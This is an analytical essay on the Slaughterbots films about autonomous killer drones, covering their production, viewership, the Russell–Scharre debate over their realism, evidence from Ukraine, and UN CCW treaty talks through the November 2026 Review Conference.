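# The Slaughterbots films and what they did for the campaign against autonomous weapons

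## The two films: story, makers, demand and audience

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit, and Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, released *Slaughterbots*. In the fictional film, which runs just under eight minutes, palm-sized drones recognise people and kill them. FLI and Russell timed the release for the first formal United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, in Geneva. A sequel, *if human: kill()*, followed on 30 November 2021, two weeks before another UN conference on the subject. FLI paid for both films and wanted each to help bring about an international treaty against weapons that select human targets on their own.

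### Background

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch (2022) and Russell (2022) both define it in almost those words. The word "selects" rules out a Predator drone, because a pilot on the ground picks the target and fires, even if software does much of the flying. Diplomats say "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and campaigners say "killer robots" for roughly the same thing.

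The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty from the early 1980s that states use to restrict particular kinds of weapon. Its members can add protocols on new weapons, and in 1995 they banned blinding lasers pre-emptively. Wareham cited that ban as a precedent in *Report on Activities* (2018), an account of the 2017 talks from the campaigners' side. Every five years or so the members hold a Review Conference, where they can decide to start work on new rules. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and at the Review Conference of December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts to hold formal discussions. The group's first session was postponed from April 2017 to August, then cancelled for lack of money. It could meet only after Brazil, which had paid no dues since 2010, settled its debt. Eighty-six countries took part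 in the session, held on 13–17 November.

The CCW works by consensus, so any member state, including those with the most advanced weapons programmes, can veto a decision. Future of Life Institute (2023) complained of a forum "where a small minority wield vetoes to prevent progress". This makes the CCW a difficult audience for a film meant to influence it, because persuading most of the governments is not enough.

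The main pressure group at the talks is Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Human Rights Watch co-founded it in 2012, and it went public in 2013. In 2017, when Mary Wareham was its coordinator, the coalition wanted states to negotiate a protocol by the end of 2019 that would ban fully autonomous weapons. FLI's founders, by contrast, set it up in 2014 to reduce extreme, large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence.

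Before the film, researchers had mostly made their case in open letters. FLI published the best known in 2015, and by November 2017 more than 20,000 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, according to Cussins (2017) in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*. In August 2017 Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, then at Google's parent company Alphabet, led a second letter urging the UN to act. The Guardian put the number of experts involved at 116 in *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for outright ban of killer robots* (2017), and Cussins later put it at over 130 leaders of AI companies. In the week before the film appeared, AI researchers in Canada and Australia also wrote to their prime ministers. The campaign already had many famous and expert supporters, but in Russell's view it lacked an audience that understood what worried them.

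### The 2017 film

*Slaughterbots* opens with a product launch that Vice compared to a Steve Jobs presentation. The chief executive of a fictional company called StratoEnergetics shows a live audience a tiny drone, which dodges when he tries to catch it. It carries cameras, the kind of facial recognition already found on phones, and a small shaped charge, an explosive formed to direct its force one way. The drone flies at a mannequin and blasts open its skull, and the audience claps and laughs. The executive then plays footage of the drone killing people and assures the audience that "these are all bad guys".

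Next he offers the drones in bulk. As they pour out of an aircraft over a city, he explains that a $25 million order buys enough to kill half the population, "the bad half". Xconomy's *Campaign Against Killer Robots Depicts Bleak Future as Nations Meet* quotes that line. The screen behind him shows a targeting profile with fields for age, sex, fitness, uniform and ethnicity, so the buyer can target people by description, without a list of names.

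Unidentified attackers then use the drones to kill a selected group of senators at the US Capitol. Drones go on to kill thousands of students in attacks on a dozen universities, according to CNN (2017). Some attach themselves to the outside of a building and blow holes in the wall to let others in. In the last attack, two men open the back of a van, and a swarm flies out with a noise like locusts, enters a lecture hall and hunts down particular students. A newsreader wonders about the motive and mentions a video, shared by the victims, that exposed corruption. The executive returns to explain that data can identify an enemy, "even by a hashtag".

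The product demonstration and the massacre both depend on the weapon's ability to kill only selected people. The executive presents this selectivity as a moral improvement on bombs that kill whoever is nearby, but it also lets the unknown attackers murder everyone who shared a video while leaving the people in the next seats alive.

Russell appears as himself for about the last forty seconds. He says the film is "more than just speculation" and shows the result of "integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have". He grants that AI could do enormous good, "even in defense", but says that letting machines choose to kill people would be devastating to security and freedom, and that "the window to act is closing fast". Paul Scharre, a defence analyst in Washington, disputed most of this within weeks. FLI made its practical requests outside the film. *FLI November, 2017 Newsletter*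 (Kumar, 2017) lists them as sharing the video, signing the open letter, writing to an elected representative, and supporting Stop Killer Robots.

### How Russell came to make it

Russell told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in an interview with Crowder (2017), that the film came about because he thought he and his colleagues were failing to get the danger across to the public, the press or officials. In one meeting, a very senior US Defense Department official told him "with a straight face" that the department's experts had looked into it and found no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI of the *Terminator* films. Russell and his colleagues had never been worried about that. He reasoned that if someone so senior had misunderstood, probably everyone else had too, and that a video might correct this where letters had not.

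So he wrote a one-page treatment. He happened to meet people who could produce a film, and they turned it into a script and rewrote it until "not much of my original treatment remained". The product launch, which most reviewers described first, was entirely the idea of the production company, Space Digital, at MediaCityUK in Salford. The company probably also came up with the film's name, which came from a list of ten or fifteen names people might use for such weapons once they were common. FLI provided the money after everyone had roughly agreed on the script. Matt Wood was the writer and Stewart Sugg the director.

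Other accounts give FLI a larger role at the start. Prolific North, a trade outlet for the media industry in northern England, reported that the institute had approached Space Digital, and Stewart Sugg's *Viral Short* describes the film as an FLI commission. These accounts can probably all be true, since a funder that approves the script and pays for the shoot has commissioned the film in the ordinary sense. Xconomy's attribution of the film to Stop Killer Robots looks like a mistake, because Wareham, who ran the coalition, credited FLI with producing it.

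All the drones are computer-generated, including the one in the executive's hand, though Crowder had assumed that the crew flew a remote-controlled model for the opening scene. The film is therefore not evidence of what any machine can do. It persuades viewers on that point through good visual effects and Russell's word as an expert.

Russell most wanted to convey that these weapons scale. With rifles or piloted drones, an attacker who wants to kill more people needs more shooters or pilots, and having to recruit, pay and trust them limits the size of the attack. Autonomous weapons remove that limit. Russell compared this with Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software runs a loop and the company can always buy more hardware. "It's the same with death," he said. He calls the drones weapons of mass destruction, even though each one kills a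 single person, because one buyer can launch any number of them.

Russell also said in the interview, though the film leaves this out, that autonomy gains an attacker almost nothing in small numbers. Someone with a few dozen drones "may as well have human pilots", who for the time being would do the job better. The software becomes necessary only when the attacker wants to use tens of thousands. On this reasoning, the killing of thousands of students fits his argument well, but a few people with remote controls could just as easily have killed the handful of senators.

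Crowder asked Russell how a ban on governments would stop civilians from getting such drones. Russell pointed to chemical weapons, whose recipes anyone can find online. He argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention works because nobody can mass-produce the weapons openly and chemical companies have to check who is ordering 500 tons of a precursor. The purpose of a treaty on autonomous weapons would likewise be to keep large quantities off the market, and a few homemade ones would not defeat it. He did not want to ban military AI in general, and was happy for armies to use it for logistics, intelligence analysis and missile defence.

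Russell thought a ban within ten years was less likely than not, but that an informal moratorium, or a partial ban covering only anti-personnel weapons, might be achievable. That is a more modest standard for judging the film than its closing appeal suggests.

### Release and screening

Russell showed the film in Geneva on Monday 13 November 2017, the opening day of the talks, at a side event that Stop Killer Robots held for delegates and anyone else who wanted to attend. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, gave the introductory remarks, and member organisations presented new reports on human control and on European governments' positions. The conference itself did not screen the film during its five days of official meetings, though news stories, including NTD's, often described the event as a presentation at the UN convention.

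Sources differ by a day on when the film was released. FLI gives 13 November, the date of the Geneva launch, but the film went online on the 12th. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, gives the 12th in *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute, Publishes Critically Acclaimed Short-Film* (2017), as does NTD for the YouTube upload. Boyle (2017) was already describing the film that day in *AI activists make a movie about killer robots*, and Xconomy's reporter found it through Boyle's article and watched it that Sunday night. Vice's statement that FLI released the film "on Friday", which would be the 10th, is probably an error, as no other source gives that date.

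The expert group ended its week by agreeing to keep talking the following year.

### The 2021 sequel and the 2025 video

*if human: kill()* is a montage of invented news reports instead of a single story. Axios' *A dark view of the future of autonomous weapons* (2021) describes drones and gun-carrying robots that use facial recognition to kill protesters and police, help with bank robberies and assassinate scientists. DroneDJ's *Future of Life Institute continues call to ban AI-powered drone swarms* also mentions attacks on polling stations and nightclubs, and weapons with instructions as crude as "kill men" or "kill women". At the end, two fighters who are about to kill each other notice that an autonomous drone has found them both, and they act together to survive.

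States hardly figure in any of this. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded FLI, told Axios that the weapons in the film would "mainly" be used "by civilians on civilians", because they are small and cheap enough to spread. He also argued that it is not in the interest of the great powers, whose consent the CCW requires, to let a weapon of mass destruction become affordable to everyone.

The larger change was that the sequel presented autonomous weapons as a current threat, whereas the first film was about a future that governments could still prevent. The Future of Life Institute's *If Human* says that the original "warned the world of what was coming" and that the sequel shows these weapons "have arrived". The institute based this mainly on Libya, where UN investigators had reported a 2020 attack involving the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone. Its *Real-Life Technologies that Prove Autonomous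 Weapons are Already Here* treats the case as the first documented use of an autonomous weapon in a real military operation. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) was more careful, saying that such weapons "may have" killed people there.

The Future of Life Institute also used "slaughterbot" more broadly in its new message. In the 2017 film, a slaughterbot was a palm-sized drone that came in swarms and recognised its victim's face. *Slaughterbots are here* uses the term for any autonomous weapons system that targets humans. In that sense, one military drone picking its own human target in a civil war would make the headline true, but it would not show that anyone could buy the weapon viewers had seen in the film's lecture hall.

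The request to the UN was more specific than in 2017. In its press release for the launch, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), the Future of Life Institute called for a new international treaty with legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, including a ban on those that target people. It took both points from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a leading role in developing the laws of war. The ICRC's position had the advantage that diplomats already knew it and a government could adopt it without endorsing anything about swarms. It also resembled the partial, anti-personnel ban that Russell had mentioned as a fallback four years earlier.

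FLI supplemented the film with a panel discussion, a long interview with Tegmark, Russell and the institute's Emilia Javorsky, and a link to an Amnesty International petition. The BBC broadcast Russell's Reith Lecture on AI in warfare in the same fortnight, on 8 December, though the timing may have been a coincidence. The Review Conference closed on 17 December without consensus on a ban.

A third video, *Slaughterbots and the urgent fight to stop them*, came out on 26 March 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. On the accompanying page, *The urgent fight to stop Slaughterbots*, the institute now claims that a majority of UN states already favour a treaty, rather than presenting one as an idea in need of supporters. It says the treaty would prohibit the most dangerous and unpredictable autonomous weapons and regulate those that people can meaningfully control, and it asks viewers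 whether their own country will join.

### Who watched

FLI quotes a figure of over 70 million views for the first film. Six weeks after the release, Scharre gave a figure of over 2 million in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Eight months later, DW's *Should 'killer robots' be banned?* (2018) gave more than 2.5 million. Jones (2021) reported in the *FLI December 2021 Newsletter* that the sequel had over 10 million views within three weeks.

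| Film | Date of count | Views | Platform | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots* | soon after release | over 400,000 | YouTube | Prolific North |
| *Slaughterbots* | soon after release | over 1.3 million | YouTube | NTD |
| *Slaughterbots* | 22 December 2017 | over 2 million | not stated, almost certainly YouTube | CNAS |
| *Slaughterbots* | 27 August 2018 | over 2.5 million | YouTube | DW |
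| *Slaughterbots* | 30 November 2021 | over 70 million | not stated | Future of Life Institute |
| *if human: kill()* | 8 December 2021 | about 2 million | YouTube | YouTube's public counter |
| *if human: kill()* | December 2021 | over 3 million | not stated | DroneDJ |
| *if human: kill()* | 21 December 2021 | over 10 million | YouTube, Facebook and Twitter | Jones |

The jump from 2.5 million to 70 million probably reflects a change in what was counted. Between December 2017 and August 2018 the YouTube count rose by about 60,000 a month, a rate that would have brought it to about 5 million by November 2021. The video may have caught on a second time, but it is more likely that FLI added up views across platforms, as Jones did openly for the sequel, and perhaps included copies uploaded by other people. FLI gave no breakdown of the 70 million, so outsiders can't check it. The YouTube counts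 are a safer basis for comparing the two films, and they show that the sequel had about as many views after eight days as the original had after six weeks.

Even a well-sourced view count measures less than it seems to. Platforms count a play as a view once it reaches a minimum length, which varies between them. Facebook has long used three seconds, which in an autoplaying feed may pass before the executive finishes his first sentence. Jones wrote that over 10 million people had watched the sequel, but views don't measure the number of people, since one person can play a film several times and a full classroom can watch a single play. View counts also don't show whether viewers believed the film or acted on it, and they count a teenager in Ohio the same as a Russian diplomat who can block a treaty.

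Awards are an even weaker sign. In its press release for the sequel, FLI says the original "won awards at Cannes" but doesn't name the competition. Cannes hosts advertising and corporate-film prizes as well as the film festival, so this doesn't necessarily mean the film won a festival prize.

Press coverage is better documented. Wareham's report lists at least 369 articles about the November 2017 talks, 161 of them in English and the rest in ten other languages, and she called the film "central" to the coverage. Television, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, Fox News and Business Insider all covered the film. CNN's reporter described it as a "sensationalistic turn" for a movement that had until then relied on academic language. But the 369 articles are about the talks in general, and the list starts on 6 November with the Canadian and Australian letters, nearly a week before the film was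 online. It also includes dozens of reprints of Agence France-Presse and Associated Press stories. Scharre's estimate that the film had sparked "dozens of news stories" is probably more accurate for the film alone. Some of the listed pieces were hostile, including a *Guardian* article in which the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati explained why, as a pacifist, he did not support the campaign.

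## Whether the scenario was realistic

Paul Scharre, who works at the Washington think tank CNAS, published the best-known criticism of the film in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017. He had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. He agreed with FLI that the technology for such drones existed, but he doubted the other steps needed before they could be used in a massacre. He called the film "very much science fiction" and said its polish hid "leaps of logic".

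### The exchange in IEEE Spectrum

Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), itself hostile to the film, quotes the four assumptions that Scharre thought the plot needed:

- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

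Scharre wrote that these assumptions range from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". He took the killers to be terrorists, though the film never identifies them. If a state did the killing, the scenario would need only the first two assumptions.

Russell, Tegmark and their FLI colleagues Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn replied in January 2018, and Scharre answered in February. In CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he said he wanted to clarify the disagreement more than prolong it. He wrote that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because that depends as much on politics and on "how human institutions react to technology" as on engineering.

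Russell and Aguirre have since argued their side at greater length. Russell did so in *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), an episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Aguirre did so about three years after the film in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

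Part of Scharre's first assumption is that governments build the drones in order to kill on a huge scale. If Russell is right about scale, nobody has to intend that, because an army that can buy a handful of Kargu drones can also buy "a couple of hundred thousand", as he said on the podcast. Aguirre added that a major military could probably develop such a weapon within a few years, through a fairly minor programme.

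Scharre was most dismissive of the film's picture of helplessness against the drones, which he called a "farce". He wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or trap small drones, and that "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the ones in the film. But chicken wire protects only the buildings that have it, and an attacker can choose a different building. Aguirre made a similar point in a later discussion, saying that a city would have to defend every soft target and that the expense and anxiety would be a heavy burden even if the defences worked.

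Two weeks after the film came out, Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops cheap autonomous drones, published *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (Weaver, 2017). He concluded from rough estimates that weapons like those in the film would not be hard to mass-produce. He also found that defensive research concentrated on military convoys, whose guards can open fire. Cities need a cheap defense that won't maim bystanders, and he saw no comparable effort to develop one. He recommended funding that research. He thought autonomous weapons were inevitable, so his article supports the film's warning much more than its request for a ban.

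Scharre thought governments could keep sophisticated military weapons out of terrorists' hands. Aguirre pointed out that manufacturers sell to many governments and that weapons often travel onwards, as they have from Syria to Hezbollah. Scharre also thought nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as nothing stops them from driving cars into crowds, so a ban would not help there. Russell had already accepted most of this second claim in his *Bulletin* interview.

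By February 2018 the two sides expected much the same trend but still disagreed about how large the attacks would become. Scharre (2018) noted in his second article that armed groups had just sent 13 home-made drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. He predicted more such attacks, larger and more autonomous, with drones eventually cooperating as swarms. But he did not expect these groups to reach a scale that would make "weapons of mass destruction" a reasonable description.

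### Whether a drone swarm is a weapon of mass destruction

Aguirre's essay uses Russell's point about scale to define a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill a great many others with almost no supporting organisation. He thought cheap, pilotless anti-personnel drones would meet this definition, and that people would be more willing to use them than nuclear weapons because they spare buildings and because an attacker who can single out a hated group may feel fewer qualms.

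Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons who appeared on the podcast with Russell, gave a different reason for using the term. He said nuclear, chemical and biological weapons all do great harm that their users can't control. In a swarm of 10,000 drones, even a tiny error rate means many wrong targets, and one drone's mistake can spread to all the others. His argument is hard to reconcile with that of Aguirre, who worries about a swarm like the one in the film, which kills exactly the people its owner chose.

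Whichever definition is better, the scenario is realistic only if somebody could kill thousands of people this way. A commenter in the thread *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* told Aguirre they were sceptical. Three years after the film, the commenter wrote, nobody seemed to be developing such drones in public, which suggested they were less easy to develop or less useful than FLI claimed. The commenter also argued that small drones can't fly far or for long, that most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles at any given moment, and that warnings would spread by phone within minutes. Building hundreds of thousands of purpose-built drones would, in the commenter's view, be a serious industrial project, well beyond the means of a terrorist group.

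Aguirre replied that the film was meant to be speculative, and asked whether the commenter would make the same complaint about *The Day After*, the 1983 television drama about nuclear war. He pointed to the Kargu as evidence that companies were developing such weapons. He also thought the commenter had assumed that defenders' technology would improve while attackers' would not. But he agreed that for attacks that kill a thousand people or more, "the far greater risk is smaller state actors". This position is stronger than the film's because it no longer depends on Scharre's last two assumptions. It is also less frightening, because a government is much easier to deter than two men with a van.

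More recent writers have mostly returned to the technology. *Drone Swarms*, a US government monograph, says that the film's technology "is not theoretical". Choussat (2026) argues that most of what a drone weapon of mass destruction requires already exists, an argument that also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*. They may well be right, but Scharre had accepted nearly as much in 2018. If the components have been available for years and nobody has carried out such an attack, something other than engineering has been preventing it, which is closer to Scharre's position than to theirs.

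### What has happened in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of small drones as lethal weapons. They cause roughly 70–80% of battlefield casualties, according to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, apparently in late 2025, Scharre said that tens of thousands of drones were operating on the front lines, but that people flew most of them by remote control and the drones were "not really working cooperatively in any way".

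McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, reports that both armies in the Ukraine war have used drones that apply AI to navigate, recognise targets and guide themselves to them. She calls these drones semi-autonomous, as does Steckler (2026) in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. McAuliffe, who works on weapons technology at the University of Notre Dame, wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield. She thought a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible within a few years.

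Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reached the same conclusion from more than a dozen interviews. Its strict test required a single weapon to navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot. Ukraine's government does want such weapons. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then deputy prime minister, as saying "We strive for full autonomy".

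Two reports from 2026 suggest that the film's scenario may already be real in parts of Ukraine. One of them, *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times, describes Hornet drones that reportedly hit Russian supply links around Mariupol in June "without human intervention". It also says that people had programmed the drones to lock on to targets, which leaves open whether a person had picked each target in advance. If so, the drones attacked on their own but did not choose their targets. They were also attacking supplies, whereas the drones in the film hunt people.

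The other report is closer to the film. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* mentions "early reports" of a Ukrainian drone that locks on to Russian soldiers' faces and then fires. If that is accurate, much of the film's weapon now exists. But the article, from a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, offers no details, and one sentence about early reports is weak evidence. It also calls slaughterbots "a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields". That is hard to reconcile with McAuliffe or Euromaidan Press unless the word now covers any cheap drone that kills people, and FLI's own use of it had moved toward that meaning by 2021.

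Russell argues that autonomous weapons could kill on a large scale without many people to operate them, but Scharre told 80,000 Hours that 10,000 drones on the Ukrainian front need about 10,000 people to fly them. So the war has shown that cheap drones can kill very large numbers of people when a large workforce operates them, but not yet what happens without that workforce. Both armies have a strong reason to try drones without pilots, since a drone that needs no signal from a pilot can keep going when the enemy uses jamming.

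### What $25 million would buy

In the film, a $25 million order buys enough drones to kill half a city. Two cost figures allow a rough check of this claim.

In his essay, Aguirre estimated a cost of $400 per death. He assumed that mass-produced drones would cost $100 each and that half would succeed, which gives $200 per death, and then doubled that to cover delivery. Founders Pledge cites this as a projection of "below $400" and says that Ukraine is "almost there", because its drones can evidently kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000.

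At $400 per death, $25 million would kill 62,500 people, or half of a city of 125,000. At $1,000 it would kill 25,000, or half of a city of 50,000. Killing half of a city of one million would require a cost of $50 per death, which is less than Aguirre's price for a single drone. The executive's claim therefore holds for a large town but not for a big city. Even 25,000 deaths would be more than eight times the number of people killed on 11 September 2001.

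Neither figure is reliable enough to support a much stronger conclusion, because Aguirre did not measure any of his three inputs and both figures are very sensitive to them. If one drone in ten succeeded instead of one in two, the cost would be $2,000 per death and the same order would kill 12,500 people.

The Ukrainian figure is better grounded in events, but it describes a different activity. Pilots achieve it over months, against soldiers whose positions other drones have already spotted, and with an army that supplies replacements and learns from failures. Founders Pledge doesn't say whether the $1,000 includes any of that support. By Aguirre's definition, a weapon that needs an army to support it is not a weapon of mass destruction, so a low cost per death in Ukraine is not evidence that drones have become one.

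Civilians in a city have no jammers or trenches and wouldn't expect an attack, so the first deaths might cost the attacker less than deaths at the front. After that, people would stay inside, and each further death would cost more. Whether the film's scenario is realistic depends on how steeply the cost would rise, which can't be worked out from an average taken from attacks on one soldier at a time.

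### The forecasts

Founders Pledge also cites two questions from Metaculus, a site where volunteers estimate the probability of future events. One was whether anyone would carry out an assassination with an autonomous weapon by 2025, and it resolved "no" in January 2025. Founders Pledge calls this "a close one", but its evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, not from any near-miss by an assassin.

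The other question is whether slaughterbots will kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035. Founders Pledge gives the forecast in 2026 as 75%. A snapshot of the question page, Wombat's *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict*, shows 68% from 53 forecasters around November 2024. About a year later it was 80% from 59 forecasters, according to the sidebar of another Metaculus page, Anthony's *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge* (2018). The group of forecasters is small and their estimate has moved up and down, but it has stayed well above 50%.

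Fifty deaths is also a low threshold, since a lone gunman in Las Vegas killed more people six weeks before the film came out. If the forecast comes true, it will show that these weapons have spread beyond armies, as Russell and Tegmark feared, but not that they can destroy a city. Scharre also predicted in 2018 that armed groups would get more capable drones.

### How Scharre's objections have held up

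Scharre's doubt about mass production has held up worst. Armies now use small lethal drones by the tens of thousands, and according to Founders Pledge the US military set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in April 2026. Steckler, using autonomous drones as a case study, counts eight bottlenecks that slow the American military's adoption of AI, so it is still some way from having the weapons it wants. But Scharre himself now explains the economics much as Russell did in 2017. He told 80,000 Hours that autonomy would let one person launch 100 drones and would encourage armies to "crank out a lot of these things". The other half of his objection still stands. Governments are building these drones to fight armies, and there is no good evidence that any government is building them to exterminate a population.

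He was also too confident about defence. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Scientific American that countries like the US have spent billions on detecting small drones, which is difficult because a radar sensitive enough to see them also picks up birds. Casualty figures from Ukraine also suggest that defence is difficult, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because they don't include how many drones the defences stopped. Nobody has tested a city's defences against an autonomous swarm.

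His objections about terrorists have held so far, and Aguirre's concession about smaller states supports them. But they have not faced a hard test, because armies have hardly any fully autonomous anti-personnel drones for terrorists to steal.

In the same interview, Scharre expected only isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years, and large-scale swarm warfare perhaps decades later. His timeline is slower than McAuliffe's, though he admitted that the pace of AI continually surprises him. He finds autonomous weapons concerning but worries more about AI combined with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

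He still regards a complete ban as unrealistic because no major military power supports one, but he considers a ban on autonomous weapons that target people "worth exploring". Such weapons are less useful to armies than ones that attack radars or tanks, and a soldier can climb out of a tank but "can't stop being a person". He warns that a country could send swarms against people whom an algorithm has labelled as enemies from their phone contacts or social media posts. This closely resembles the executive's boast about hashtags in the film.

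## What governments did, from 2017 to November 2026

Nine years after *Slaughterbots*, there is no treaty on autonomous weapons, and CCW members have not agreed to start negotiating one, although many more governments want a treaty than when the film came out. The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block negotiations, and this limited what any film could achieve in Geneva.

### 2017 to 2021

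In November 2017 the expert group had no authority to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, and it agreed only to meet again. Russell recalls that the Russian ambassador responded to his presentation by angrily asking, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and insisting that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Russell doesn't say whether the ambassador was reacting to the film or only to the talk.

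At the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, a majority of countries wanted to negotiate binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch (2021), which listed 40 governments that had called for new law. It held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing negotiations. The United States instead proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, an idea few others liked. Russia and other opponents had already kept the expert group from submitting a report on that year's meetings (Klare, 2022, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*).

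The conference closed two and a half weeks after FLI released its sequel. Members gave the experts only ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", which did not commit any member to a treaty or other specific action.

### The expert group's report and the General Assembly votes

In 2023 CCW members gave the group the more definite task of agreeing on "a set of elements of an instrument", which might or might not be a treaty. From 2024 the Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a single draft, known as the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that this draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

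Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and another in December 2024, by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against both, and the United States voted against neither. In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, approved a third by 156 to 5. The votes show governments' positions, but the resolutions aren't binding, and the Assembly can't order CCW members to negotiate.

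The expert group finished on 4 September 2026. That day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the group might fail to agree. It did agree, but on a weaker text. According to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, American and Russian representatives had deleted or diluted widely supported provisions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticises the text more mildly, saying it fell short of the progress made during the talks but was a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

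The group did agree on a description of the weapons. It covers a combination of weapons and technical components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari calls the group's report a diplomatic breakthrough and the description a mixed success. Under earlier drafts, the components had to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that merely sends data to a missile battery. "Operating together" is looser, and Sari points out that a sensor might now count because it *could* feed a weapon's targeting. States might then have to give it the legal review required for new weapons. Either wording covers the weapon in the film, a palm-sized drone that finds and kills people on its own.

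### The Seventh Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference, planned for 16–20 November 2026, was the members' next chance to open negotiations based on this text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports both Schialer's draft and a new vote in the First Committee. On 29 October, 163 countries supported a call for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine countries abstained.

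A government could vote for "an instrument" without wanting a treaty, so the figure of 163 overstates support for binding rules. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted fewer supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they still made up about three-quarters of its 128 parties.

The opponents argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. Reuters reported governments' positions on the opening day in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Russia had not announced a position but had resisted binding rules before. Britain, France and Germany were willing to negotiate but wanted to leave open whether the result would be binding.

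Russia nearly kept the conference from discussing any of this. The week before, two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas after Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day and that any member be able to cut them off. Russia was targeting the European Union, an observer that regularly used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine, as Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks*. The United States also objected to these conditions, so the two main opponents of a treaty were not working together on everything. The same dispute disrupted the first day of the Review Conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

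Schialer's proposal nevertheless won majority backing early in the week, and a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the text after that.

| When | What the draft committed states to |
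|---|---|
| Before the conference | negotiating a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | to "negotiate" or to "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiating a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | a "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
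| Saturday, about 2:00 | to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

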